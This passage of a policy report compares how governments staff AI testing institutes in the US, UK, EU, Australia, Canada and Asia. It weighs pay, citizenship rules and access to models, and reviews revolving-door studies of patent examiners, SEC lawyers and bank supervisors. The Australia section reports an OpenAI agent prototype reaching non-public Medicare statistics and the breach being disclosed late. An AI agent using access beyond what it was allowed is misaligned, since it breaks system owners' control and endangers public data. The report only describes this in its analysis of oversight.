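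The White House has lost technology staff too. David Sacks, who had led its AI policy, moved to an advisory council early in 2026, and Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser, stepped down that year. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Thomas Lind, head of policy for the National Cyber Director, planned to leave. The director, Sean Cairncross, was in a dispute with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over how the administration should respond to AI. CAISSI staff may therefore have found it hard to tell which officials wanted their results.

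Sacks and Krishnan had backgrounds in technology investment, so their departures didn't reduce the government's ability to test models. But their departures left fewer people near the President who might explain why that ability matters.

### Officials who join the companies

Some people who left the government joined AI companies. Dean Ball, who helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser, joined OpenAI in July 2026, according to Financial News (2026). He leads a new team, Strategic Futures, and works on the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance (Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026)). Ball has been a vocal critic of both the AI industry and the government.

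Anthropic has recruited from both parties. Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined its board in February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). The Revolving Door Project lists four former Biden officials at the company. One of them, Joel Meyer, set up the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force and now runs Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. The other three, Tarun Chhabra, Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee, served on the National Security Council staff.

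None of these officials seems to have tested frontier models in government. The companies hired them for their knowledge of policy, national security and how agencies work, so their departures don't directly explain the shortage of testers. But governments do lose people who could have told a minister what a test result meant for a decision, or helped a new technical team get something done.

The lists also mix more and less worrying cases. Liddell left the White House five years before he joined Anthropic's board, so he probably knows little about current policy that isn't public. Ball's knowledge was much more recent. Financial News reports that academics and policy experts worry about how such moves will affect future rules, while other observers suspect an attempt to influence regulation. A company may also simply need someone who understands the laws it must follow.

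The companies have plenty of money for this. The Revolving Door Project says Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. At that rate, its lobbying for the full year would cost about 70 percent of what the government allocates to CAISSI.

Neither institute appears to publish how many staff leave each year or where they go, so we can't tell how many testers have followed these officials into the companies.

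### Why AISI has done better

Pay explains less of the difference in hiring than one might expect. The standard federal pay scale stopped at about $195,000 in 2025, nearly the same as AISI's top advertised salary. Neither institute can match what developers pay, yet only AISI has hired in large numbers. Its allowance has probably been necessary, because someone at level 7 would otherwise earn £71,525 and fewer people could afford to take the job. But the allowance can't explain why people who could earn millions at a company chose to work for the government.

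CAISI's small budget limits its number of posts, but the centre doesn't obviously have less money per person than AISI. Its $10 million came to about $500,000 for each of the 20 or so people it had in late 2025, while AISI has roughly $350,000 for each of its 250 staff. The comparison is crude, since both budgets also have to cover things like computing, and the centre may have fewer people now. But it suggests that, at the same amount per person, the United States would need a much larger total budget to build a team the size of Britain's.

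CAISSI has remained small even though the United States should have better access to models than Britain. Most leading developers are American, and in September 2026 the White House was apparently able to get models for its own testers before AISI could see them. AISI built its team mostly while it had good access, so access may well be necessary for recruitment, but the American case suggests that it isn't sufficient.

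Both institutes also dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, but AISI continued to grow, so the change of name probably did less harm than what the American government did afterwards. AISI has kept its funding and its access to Downing Street under three Prime Ministers from two parties. The American centre's parent body dismissed staff, and the centre itself had two directors in four months and then none, and stopped publishing. A specialist choosing between them could reasonably expect AISI to exist in two years with much the same purpose, but would find CAISI's future harder to predict.

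Burns's removal may have done lasting damage to recruitment. Specialists can choose to accept low pay, but they can't change where they used to work. Anthropic employs nearly a third of the safety staff whom Glass.ai counted at four leading developers. If candidates conclude that a job there now disqualifies them, the centre could lose many of the people best placed to do its work. Staff at other companies might also hesitate to apply, because a future administration could fall out with their employer.

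This comparison covers only two institutes, which differ in many ways. London also has fewer frontier developers competing for staff than San Francisco, and a British researcher who doesn't want to emigrate has fewer alternatives to AISI than an American has to CAISI. Interviews with people who turned down or left each institute would help separate these causes, but nobody seems to have published any. The evidence that political interference harms staffing is still fairly strong, because it led the American centre to lose a director with frontier experience whom it had already hired.

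## How the European Union, Canada, Australia and Asian countries find specialists

Most countries, unlike Britain and the United States, have no frontier developers at home whose staff might one day want a government job. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but neither company leads the field, and Australia has no comparable developer. Governments in countries like these have to build testing teams from a small pool of people, many of whom could earn far more abroad.

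Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* that few AI experts hold a European nationality, and that those in demand often move to the United States for higher pay. Others prefer cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels, where the AI Office is based. French employers can still hire researchers who move to Paris, but moving to London takes them out of the EU.

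Countries without frontier developers also have little say over which models they can test. When the US government briefly cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026, Australian researchers and companies lost access, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to a parliamentary inquiry. The academy warned that nobody can predict how long the next restriction will last.

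A government can bargain better if it has something the companies want. The EU has a large market and can now demand access to models from companies that sell there. Australia has land and renewable energy for data centres, and OpenAI is involved in building a very large one outside Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). A parliamentary committee wants to use this advantage and recommends that Australian agencies get early access when companies train frontier models in the country, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026).

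Both kinds of leverage have limits. A company can keep its most capable model off the European market, and Anthropic at first withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public everywhere. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports that in a May 2026 debate, members of the European Parliament said EU law did not adequately address the security risks of such models. Australia's offer of data centre sites matters only to companies that want to build there, and other countries can offer sites too.

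### Who works at the EU AI Office

The European Commission opened its AI Office in June 2024. It was to start with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024), but the office took about two years to reach that number. It had just over 100 people after a year and more than 125 by autumn 2025. In 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had passed 140 staff.

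Only some of the 140 staff at the European Commission's AI Office deal with frontier models. Over 40 work in the AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, and most of these have technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security. Other units fund research, encourage businesses to use AI or work on AI in health care.

The office has attracted some specialists of the kind AISI hires. Jan Brauner, the first member of the safety unit, came from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from AISI. But at least two people left the office for AISI in 2025, so the two organisations are competing for some of the same staff.

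Pay is one reason the office struggles to compete. In 2025 its job adverts offered salaries of between $55,000 and $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. But AISI pays its senior technical staff considerably more before tax. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said the Commission's rigid pay scales leave it little room to raise its offers.

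All Commission staff must be EU citizens, which rules out most of the people who have worked at American developers. The Commission also faces pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Baneth doubts that any written rule requires this and thinks it is an unspoken political preference. In a team of a few dozen specialists, this preference could easily prevent the office from hiring the best candidate for a post.

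Hiring is also slow. Risto Uuk, who leads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, said some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. His institute helps fund Transformer's publisher and wants the AI Act enforced strictly, but the vacancies at the top of the office support his complaint. The safety unit had no head for its first 18 months. The Commission then chose Matthieu Delescluse, who has two decades' experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant a year later. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, had been appointed by the time the office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026.

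The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for about 40 contract posts during 2027, for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. Applicants need a thorough knowledge of one EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second. They must register in the EU's general recruitment database and fill in a separate form. If a matching post comes up, the Commission may invite them to a computer-based multiple-choice test or an interview. Applications were due by 8 September 2026, and the posts depend on a 2027 budget that the EU had not yet agreed.

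The contracts last one year at first and can be extended to six years in total. A fixed term makes some sense when knowledge quickly goes out of date, but a tester who has spent six years learning how several developers behave would be hard to replace. Someone with a permanent job elsewhere may also not want to move to Brussels for a contract that guarantees only a year.

The Commission defines technical skill broadly. Its ten suggested specialisms for technologists include model evaluation, security, large-scale training, auditing and forecasting, and it also accepts strong software engineers who can show an interest in AI. It doesn't require experience at an AI developer. Because there are so few European candidates, the office will probably have to teach some recruits to test models.

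### Whether the office has enough people for its new powers

The European Commission's two units that enforce the AI Act's rules on AI models, one for compliance and one for safety, had 71 people in total when enforcement began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). If the Commission fills all 40 new posts and nobody leaves, the units will have about 111 people by the end of 2027.

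Outside estimates of the staff they need are higher. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the two units should have at least 200 staff. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Some of the 71 also work on other parts of the AI Act, so the shortfall is larger than the totals suggest.

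These targets are judgements, and the workload depends on how many companies the office investigates at once. Forkast (2026), a trade news site, reported that on 29 August the office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The requests covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency. If that report is right, the office had fewer than two and a half enforcement staff, including lawyers and administrators, for each company. It must also handle complaints from the public and reports from whistleblowers.

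The phased timetable eases the office's workload somewhat. Companies generally have until August 2027 to make models they launched before August 2025 comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office also spent the year before enforcement in technical discussions with developers, so its staff do not have to start every case from nothing. Only a few of the 30 or so providers make models capable enough to need close attention from the safety unit.

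The AI Office has fewer testers than AISI, whose staff have struggled to meet their test deadlines even though AISI has no enforcement duties. The AI Office's findings may also have to support a fine that a large company challenges in court. The office probably has enough people to pursue a few serious cases, but too few to test every leading model independently and keep up with each new version.

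A scientific panel of 60 independent specialists, which first met shortly before August, advises the Commission. It can formally alert the office if its members suspect that a model poses a risk across the EU. The Commission could not hire these specialists full time, and as part-time advisers they cannot run a testing programme.

The Commission also uses contractors for evaluations. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, with separate lots for risks such as cyber attacks, loss of control, and chemical and biological weapons. Contractors avoid two of the office's worst recruitment problems because they can employ people of any nationality and don't have to follow the Commission's pay scales.

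But Lawfare notes that independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models are even fewer than the staff in the AI Office's own unit. The best-known evaluators now also work inside developers. An organisation that examines OpenAI's systems under OpenAI's confidentiality terms would be an awkward choice to test the company for a regulator. Like an American agency, the Commission also needs its own staff able to check a contractor's work.

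### Australia's institute before and after the Medicare breach

Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025 and advertised the first posts over the following weeks, with most applications due by 18 January 2026. The posts were for a general manager, a head of research and testing, research scientists, engineers and risk specialists. The head of research and testing would earn A$180,000 to A$200,000 (up to about £100,000), less than the UK's AISI pays its more senior technical staff.

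The research posts required experience of evaluating frontier AI systems. Candidates can get that experience with models that anyone can download and run, so the institute was not limiting itself to people from frontier developers. All applicants had to be Australian citizens, but they could work from anywhere in the country. A similar nationality rule makes hiring difficult in Brussels.

*Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of papers from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources released under freedom of information law, describes the planned institute. It would be a branch of the department, with no legal powers and four teams: one to watch for new risks, one to test models, one to advise agencies and one to deal with regulators. The department planned to have its own testing running by 30 April 2026.

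The government gave the institute A$29.8 million over four years, an average of about A$7.5 million a year. That is around 6 percent of what AISI spends. If each specialist cost A$250,000 a year including overheads (an invented but plausible figure), the money would pay for 30 people and leave nothing for computing. The institute does not appear to publish its headcount.

The government chose Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist who had led the Royal Australian Air Force's work on AI, to run the institute. Senator David Pocock asked why ministers had not announced her appointment and why the institute had so much less money than its British and Canadian counterparts. Dudley-Nicholson reports in *AI on a budget* that Tim Ayres, the minister responsible, called the investment "substantial" and said the institute was still recruiting.

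The institute soon had more to do. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026), OpenAI discovered the breach in August but told the government only on 10 September. It sent the warning to a general inbox that officials check once a day. The breach did not involve sensitive personal data, but Australia had depended entirely on a foreign company to find and report it.

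On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory safety rules for frontier developers and a new regulator that could impose significant penalties. The AI Safety Institute would independently assess models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It would remain separate from the regulator, but companies could face penalties for refusing to let it or others check their models. The institute's testers will therefore need to keep records that stand up to a legal challenge, as well as write useful advice.

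Prins Ralston, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants the government to set out what skills the testers must have. "Where are those people in the plan?" Ralston said. The society would benefit from formal requirements for technology workers, but a team planned as a small advisory branch does need more staff to assess the world's leading models.

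By early December a parliamentary committee was still recommending more money for the institute. It also wanted evaluators to have "employee-like access" to developers, which would require even more experienced people. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, had earlier argued in Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* for up to A$100 million a year, more than 13 times the present average. That could pay for a serious testing centre, but the government would have trouble spending it well unless it opened technical posts to foreigners or persuaded many Australians to come home.

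### How Canada and Asian countries organise the work

Canada and several Asian countries have relied less on building one large government team. The table shows where each institute is housed and who does its work.

| Country | Host | Main source of specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | The federal industry department | Academics funded through CIFAR, and the National Research Council |
| Japan | The Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body | Staff on loan from ministries, agencies and companies |
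| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | University researchers, working with the technology regulator |
| South Korea | ETRI, a state-funded research institute | The institute's own researchers, with about 30 planned at its launch in 2024 |
| India | A hub within the government's IndiaAI Mission | Universities and other institutions that take on projects |
| China | An association of existing bodies | Staff of universities, state institutes and research laboratories |

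Canada opened its AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Part of the money goes through CIFAR, a research organisation in Toronto that has helped run Canada's national AI strategy since 2017. CIFAR pays academics to study AI safety while they keep their university posts, and the National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses.

Funding academics through research grants suits a country with strong universities. A professor who would not take a civil service salary may accept a grant and keep teaching students the government may later want to hire. But academics choose many of their own questions and publish on their own timetable. If a developer offered Canada two weeks with an unreleased model, officials could not tell professors to stop teaching and test it. Many professors and their students would also lack security clearance.

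Japan's institute uses staff on loan, which gives it people who understand ministries and industry without a long search for permanent recruits. Its first director, Akiko Murakami, came from an insurance company and had earlier worked at IBM. The arrangement has the usual weaknesses of secondment, including divided loyalties.

Singapore avoids some of the trouble with civil service pay and recruitment by placing its AI safety institute in a university. South Korea put its institute inside a research body that already had laboratories and engineers. Both institutes can start work faster than a new agency could. However, a university or research body has its own priorities, and a government may find it hard to redirect the staff in an emergency.

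India spreads projects among many institutions, which makes sense in a large country with many languages. A team in one state can test whether a model's safeguards work in the language spoken there, which a tester in London would probably never think to check. But a central office still needs enough expertise to choose the projects and compare the results.

China differs because it has strong developers of its own. In February 2025 Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. It brings together bodies such as Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and a think tank under the industry ministry. The association mainly connects existing groups and represents them abroad, so its staff count is a poor measure of how many specialists China has.

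Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own models and studies their risks, so its researchers can learn how a large training run works without joining a company. Few public employees elsewhere can do this. But the laboratory also has an interest in the success of the technology it evaluates, and foreign governments have little way to check how freely Chinese testers can report unwelcome results.

### Training people at home

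A country short of specialists can train more of them, which is slow and expensive but also benefits universities and businesses. Singapore's government will invest more than A$1.13 billion in public AI research through 2030, according to the Australian Academy of Science. The academy, which has an interest in research funding, wants Australia to spend A$200 million a year for ten years on high-performance computing, partly so that researchers can do advanced work there. Most of this money would not train safety testers, but people need powerful computers to learn to run large experiments.

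The main weakness of training specialists is that graduates leave. Ilya Sutskever, one of the most influential researchers in the field, earned his doctorate at the University of Toronto, worked at Google and then co-founded OpenAI in San Francisco. Canada helped train him, but an American company got most of the benefit. Training is still worthwhile if some graduates stay, but a country that pays for it without creating good jobs will mainly supply foreign employers.

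### Bringing emigrants back

Recruiting citizens who already work abroad is much faster. They satisfy citizenship rules and may bring frontier experience that is unavailable at home. The AI Office's recruits from AISI and Oxford show that some people will move to a European public body if the work is important enough.

To bring emigrants back, a government has to offer competitive pay, a senior role and often help finding a job for a partner. Even then, few are likely to return, and those who do can leave again. Citizenship rules also limit whom a government can recruit. The AI Office can hire a German engineer from San Francisco but not an American colleague who worked on the same safeguards. Australia and the EU would probably gain more specialists by opening some technical posts to foreigners, as AISI does, than through any campaign aimed only at emigrants.

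### Sharing the work among institutes

Small teams can achieve more by dividing the testing between them. The institutes formed an international network in November 2024. By early 2026 the Australian government was using the network's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was already public, and found that small differences in method could change the results.

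That finding is useful to a new institute, which can adopt a shared method instead of discovering the same problems alone. Members can also contribute what they know best, such as local languages or a particular type of cyber attack. Taking part mainly requires staff time to agree on the tasks, run them the same way and explain any differences, so a team of 20 or 30 people may have to give up some of its own testing.

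Sharing works less well for unreleased models. Anyone could download Llama, but an institute that receives an unreleased model from OpenAI normally cannot pass it to a partner without permission. The network also cannot force a company to cooperate or an intelligence agency to share information. Australia's parliamentary committee suggests that developers training models abroad could meet Australian requirements through the network. This would spare companies repeated tests, but Australia would still have to decide whether a partner's test satisfied Australian law, and what to do if the partner's government refused to share the result.

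### Relying on British or American findings

The cheapest option for a country is to read what the larger institutes publish. With three or four good advisers, it could have used AISI's findings on Claude Mythos Preview to warn its hospitals and power companies without running its own tests.

Those advisers would depend on many decisions made by other people. A British parliamentary committee found that AISI relies on voluntary cooperation from developers and on its ability to attract talent, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. In September, the White House reportedly asked companies to withhold new models from AISI, which meant that countries relying on British results could lose them. American results could not replace them, because the centre in Washington had stopped publishing.

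Foreign testers may also miss local risks. AISI can measure how well a model breaks into a simulated company network, but it has no reason to check an Australian health portal. The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal was a prototype, so testing the finished model shortly before release could have come too late to prevent the breach.

Australia's defence department relies on the country's signals intelligence agency to arrange access to frontier models, but it also sees open models as a partial alternative. The department's chief AI officer, Chris Crozier, told a parliamentary hearing that a good open model with an excellent harness can give "a tremendous outcome", according to iTnews' *Defence declares "absolute acceleration" in its AI adoption*. He was talking about using AI, but open models would also help a small testing team, which could practise on them whenever it liked and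 then be ready to make good use of a few days with a closed model.

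## Whether first-hand experience makes policy better

Governments that recruit, train or borrow AI specialists expect them to improve policy. Testing this would require a way to judge policy quality and a comparison of what governments do with and without people who have frontier experience. No such comparison seems to exist for AI, so the best evidence comes from officials in other fields, such as patent examiners, securities lawyers and bank supervisors.

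### Five ways to judge a policy

| Measure | How to check it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | List the technical claims in a report or rule and ask independent experts to check them a year later | Vague claims are hard to prove wrong |
| Speed | Count the days from receiving a model to reporting on it, or from noticing a risk to having a rule in force | A fast answer may be wrong |
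| Use | Find out which decisions changed because of the work | Officials may use a poor finding because it suits them |
| Few corrections | Count the later amendments, clarifications and court defeats that fix a mistake | A rule that nobody enforces rarely needs fixing |
| Public benefit | Compare harms and costs with those in a similar place that acted differently | Places differ in many other ways |

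A policy can do well on one measure and badly on another. AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview within days, and two ministers soon drew on them in their letter to company boards, so the findings did well on speed and use. But nobody seems to have checked whether the boards then improved their security, and the public benefits only if they did.

Corrections are especially easy to miscount because legislators sometimes amend a rule to keep up with technology rather than to fix a mistake, and only mistakes count against the people who wrote it. Counting corrections could also make an official who never updates a rule look better than one who keeps it current.

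Frontier experience should help most with the accuracy of technical claims, while knowledge of government should do more to get policy used and to avoid corrections after a court defeat. A study that used only one of the five measures could therefore favour people with either background.

### The nearest evidence from AI

No published study appears to compare AI policies or government tests of AI models produced by staff who had worked for an AI developer with those produced by staff who had not. Two recent papers address related questions.

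*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines the evidence that the public and organisations send to American regulators about AI rules. It distinguishes "issue advocates", whose evidence narrows the choice of policies, from "honest brokers", whose evidence widens it. The paper does not study the regulators' own staff, but the distinction would also be useful for judging officials. A former engineer might bring a minister options that nobody else had thought of, or might rule out every option her old company disliked.

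The other paper, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), found about 18,600 academic papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. It compared the models in each paper with the best one available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.

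The academics also left out details that affect the result. Only about a fifth of the full papers on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, reported whether reasoning was switched on. An official who relied on this literature could easily underestimate what current models can do.

People from frontier developers would know that a test of an old model with its reasoning switched off proves little. But Gringras and Salahshoor did not compare testers by background, and they say they do not know why researchers chose the models they did. Inexperience could explain the gap, but so could cost, lack of access or slow publication. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because most papers don't give the date of their tests. Among the 746 papers that did and whose models had a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

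### Whether outside experience helps an official

The best-known study of officials' backgrounds, Lewis's *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), covers American federal managers. It uses the scores, from 0 to 100, that the White House budget office under George W. Bush gave to 614 federal programmes. Half of each score was for results, and the rest was for purpose and design, planning, and management. Lewis collected the career histories of the 245 people who headed the bureaus responsible, then estimated how each part of their background was related to the scores, controlling for factors such as programme type and budget size.

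About half of the political appointees had been managers in the private or non-profit sector, compared with 4 percent of the career officials. Programmes run by people with this experience scored up to a point lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Programmes whose heads had previously worked in the same bureau scored about 4 to 6 points higher. Ten more months in the post added 2 to 2.5 points, although the benefit levelled off after seven to ten years.

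Programmes run by people who had worked in Congress or the White House scored 13 to 15 points higher for purpose and design, but did no better overall. Their managers seem to have been good at stating a programme's aims in a way the White House would accept, but no better than others at achieving them. If a study of AI policy measured only whether ministers liked a proposal, researchers could mistake the same political skill for good policy.

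There are three reasons to be cautious about Lewis's findings. The budget office that scored the programmes was part of the same administration as the appointees who ran some of them. Lewis argues that any favouritism would have raised the appointees' scores, yet their programmes scored 5 to 6 points lower than those run by career officials. Presidents also don't assign managers at random, so some managers may have been given harder programmes. Finally, the advantage of having worked in the bureau became smaller and less certain when Lewis compared programmes within the same department.

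For AI, the larger problem is the study's broad definition of private experience. It would have included someone who had run a factory and now ran a grants programme, even if she knew nothing about the programme's subject. The result is good evidence that business management experience does not transfer automatically to government, but weak evidence about an engineer who used to build safeguards and now tests them.

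A study of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, comes closer. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. Many had joined from private law firms, including firms that defend companies against the SEC. They therefore knew the other side's methods, much as a former employee of an AI developer would.

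The researchers used three measures of tough enforcement: how much money the SEC won, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally. They could find the lawyer's earlier job for only 195 lawyer-case pairings, and in 141 of these the lawyer had come from a law firm. These lawyers' cases turned out no differently from the others on any of the three measures, and neither did the cases of lawyers from firms that often defended clients against the SEC.

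This could mean that an official's earlier job doesn't matter, or that two opposing effects cancelled out, with skill making a former defence lawyer tougher and loyalty making her gentler. The sample may also have been too small to detect a modest effect, and it over-represented lawyers from elite universities and those with longer service at the SEC. deHaan and colleagues therefore can't rule out an effect of either skill or loyalty, the two things people most want to know about in recruits from AI companies.

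Other research on the SEC suggests that an agency can also recruit too narrowly. Platt (2021) found almost no movement between the SEC's enforcement staff and the law firms that sue companies on behalf of investors, even though the two groups do very similar work. None of the enforcement division's upper or middle managers had worked for such a firm, and only five of the enforcement lawyers he identified at the agency in 2019 had.

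Where an agency recruits affects what its staff know, even if none of them are biased. If nearly everyone who joins a financial regulator with outside experience has defended companies, its staff will know a great deal about what companies find burdensome and less about how investors get hurt. An AI institute that recruited heavily from developers could have a similar gap. Its staff would know how a safeguard affects a product, but might include nobody who had repaired a hospital network after an attack.

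### Whether the hope of a job makes officials lenient

Most research on the revolving door is about officials who leave for industry. The most convincing study, *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018), examines more than a million decisions by the US Patent and Trademark Office, whose examiners decide whether to grant patents. Many examiners later take better-paid jobs at the law firms that file applications for inventors.

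Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to the firms that later hired them. That alone wouldn't prove anything improper, because an examiner might join a firm whose applications had impressed her. So the researchers looked at other firms where she might have hoped to work, assuming that people choose employers partly by location. Examiners also granted 6.2 to 11 percent more patents to firms in the same postal district as the one they eventually joined. Those who later left the patent office also favoured firms near their old universities, while those who stayed did not.

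The leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. It also seems to have lowered the quality of the decisions. Patents that examiners had granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later inventors, who usually cite a patent because it was useful.

This study is stronger than the others because the patent office allocates applications roughly at random to the examiners in each technical group, so examiners had little chance to pick good applications from firms they liked. The researchers could also compare how the same examiner treated different firms. They can't say whether the revolving door does more harm than good overall, because the prospect of a well-paid job may attract better examiners and make them work harder.

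The SEC study found nearly the opposite. Of the 336 lawyers, 31 percent left for private law firms. They won more money than their colleagues in cases that involved damages, and did about as well on the other two measures. Those who joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher. Lawyers whose future employer was at the 75th percentile for how often it defended such cases won 28 percent higher damages than those whose future employer was in the middle of the range. Criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were also about 7 percent more likely in their cases. Law firms presumably prefer to hire lawyers who have won SEC cases because they need people who understand them.

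deHaan and colleagues also found some signs of leniency. Lawyers in Washington who went on to these specialist firms were less likely to have pursued cases that led to criminal proceedings, and the SEC won lower damages from defendants whose law firms employed many of its former lawyers. These results appeared on only one of the three measures each time, so chance may explain some of them.

The more serious weakness is that the study covers only cases the SEC had decided to bring. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could do it much more discreetly by advising against a case. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight made this point to The New York Times, saying that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before any case reached court. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*, called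 the study interesting and creative but thought its limitations "too great to allow for meaningful conclusions". That seems too harsh, because the study does show that officials who leave for industry are not always lenient in court, even though it can't show how they behave elsewhere.

Bank supervisors provide a third case. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) draws on about 34,000 online career profiles of people who had worked for American bank regulators. More of them left for banks at times and in states where regulators were being strict, and more people also joined the regulators then. If supervisors were trading leniency for jobs, the researchers expected fewer to leave for banks when regulators were strict.

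Lucca and colleagues think this fits another explanation, which they call "regulatory schooling". Officials learn complicated rules in government and then earn more by explaining them to banks. If so, officials may favour complicated rules, because banks would pay less for help with simple ones. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* supports part of this account. Companies appointed between 10.3 and 28.9 percent more former regulators after the rules that applied to those companies became substantially stricter.

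But the banking study compares totals rather than individual decisions. Banks under pressure from regulators need more people who understand regulators, so they would hire former regulators even if some had been lenient. The study calls its test "naïve to some extent" and says it cannot rule out distortions in particular cases. Its data also come from people who chose to post their careers online.

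The study's figures on how long people stay are more useful. About 88 percent of those who became regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later. Better-educated staff left sooner, and departures rose when the economy was doing well. If Lewis is right that experience in the bureau improves performance, a regulator that keeps losing people after two years will perform worse, even if its staff never do favours for companies.

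### Which of these effects to expect in AI

*The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) notes that researchers' conclusions about the revolving door can vary by agency. Even for the closely studied SEC, *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) described the research on departing staff as inconclusive. It therefore matters which of these agencies an AI institute most resembles, and the answer differs for skill, loyalty and the hope of a job.

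Evidence from other fields is least useful for estimating the effect of skill. Lewis measured general management, and law changes slowly enough for a defence lawyer's experience to stay useful for years. An engineer's knowledge of a frontier model may be out of date within months. She could be much more useful than a former defence lawyer in her first year, but hardly more useful than her colleagues by her third. An average over all former employees would hide this decline, so a study of AI testers needs to record when each person left her company.

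The benefit of having worked in the same bureau probably carries over to AI testing. A tester who has examined five models from one company knows which of the company's assurances have held up, and she knows whom to call in the ministry when a result is urgent. But the benefit depends on continued access to new models, because without it a long-serving tester's expertise is limited to old ones.

Loyalty to a former employer could be stronger in AI than at the SEC. A defence lawyer who joins the SEC has had many clients, and her new cases will usually involve companies she has never represented. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a tester who came from one of them will repeatedly test its models and deal with her former colleagues. She may also have joined that developer because she believed in its approach to safety. But some recruits left because they had stopped believing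 in it, and they could be harder on their old company than on its rivals. We can't tell from the SEC study which is more common.

The effect of hoping for a future job has the best evidence behind it, and conditions in AI should make it stronger. In the patent study, the effect grew when firms were hiring, and AI companies are hiring heavily. After two years in the job, patent examiners earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 a year and could expect $100,000 to $160,000 at a law firm. The gap between a government tester's salary and a developer's offer can be many times larger. Because there are so few employers, almost every model a tester examines comes from a company she might want to join.

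De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a bribe requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose. The revolving door can encourage leniency without one, because officials can see which of their colleagues companies have hired. A search for incriminating emails would therefore find very little, even in an agency where leniency was common.

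Still, AI testers resemble the SEC lawyers in one respect. A tester who finds a way around a company's safeguards has demonstrated a skill that the company needs, so embarrassing the company may be the quickest way to get a job offer from it. This gives her a reason to be tough when toughness displays skill, but not when she is choosing between "serious" and "moderate" in the summary of a report, where the harsher word demonstrates nothing and may annoy a future manager. If this is right, leniency will be easier to find in testers' written judgements about risk than in their lists of jailbreaks. This is only a prediction, but it suggests that governments should have a second person check those judgements.

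The check has to involve real scrutiny. By law, a supervisor reviews every decision a patent examiner makes, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this review as mostly a "rubber stamp", because supervisors are busy with their own cases and also have to keep up their groups' output. A testing team rushing to finish before a model's release could easily fall into the same habit.

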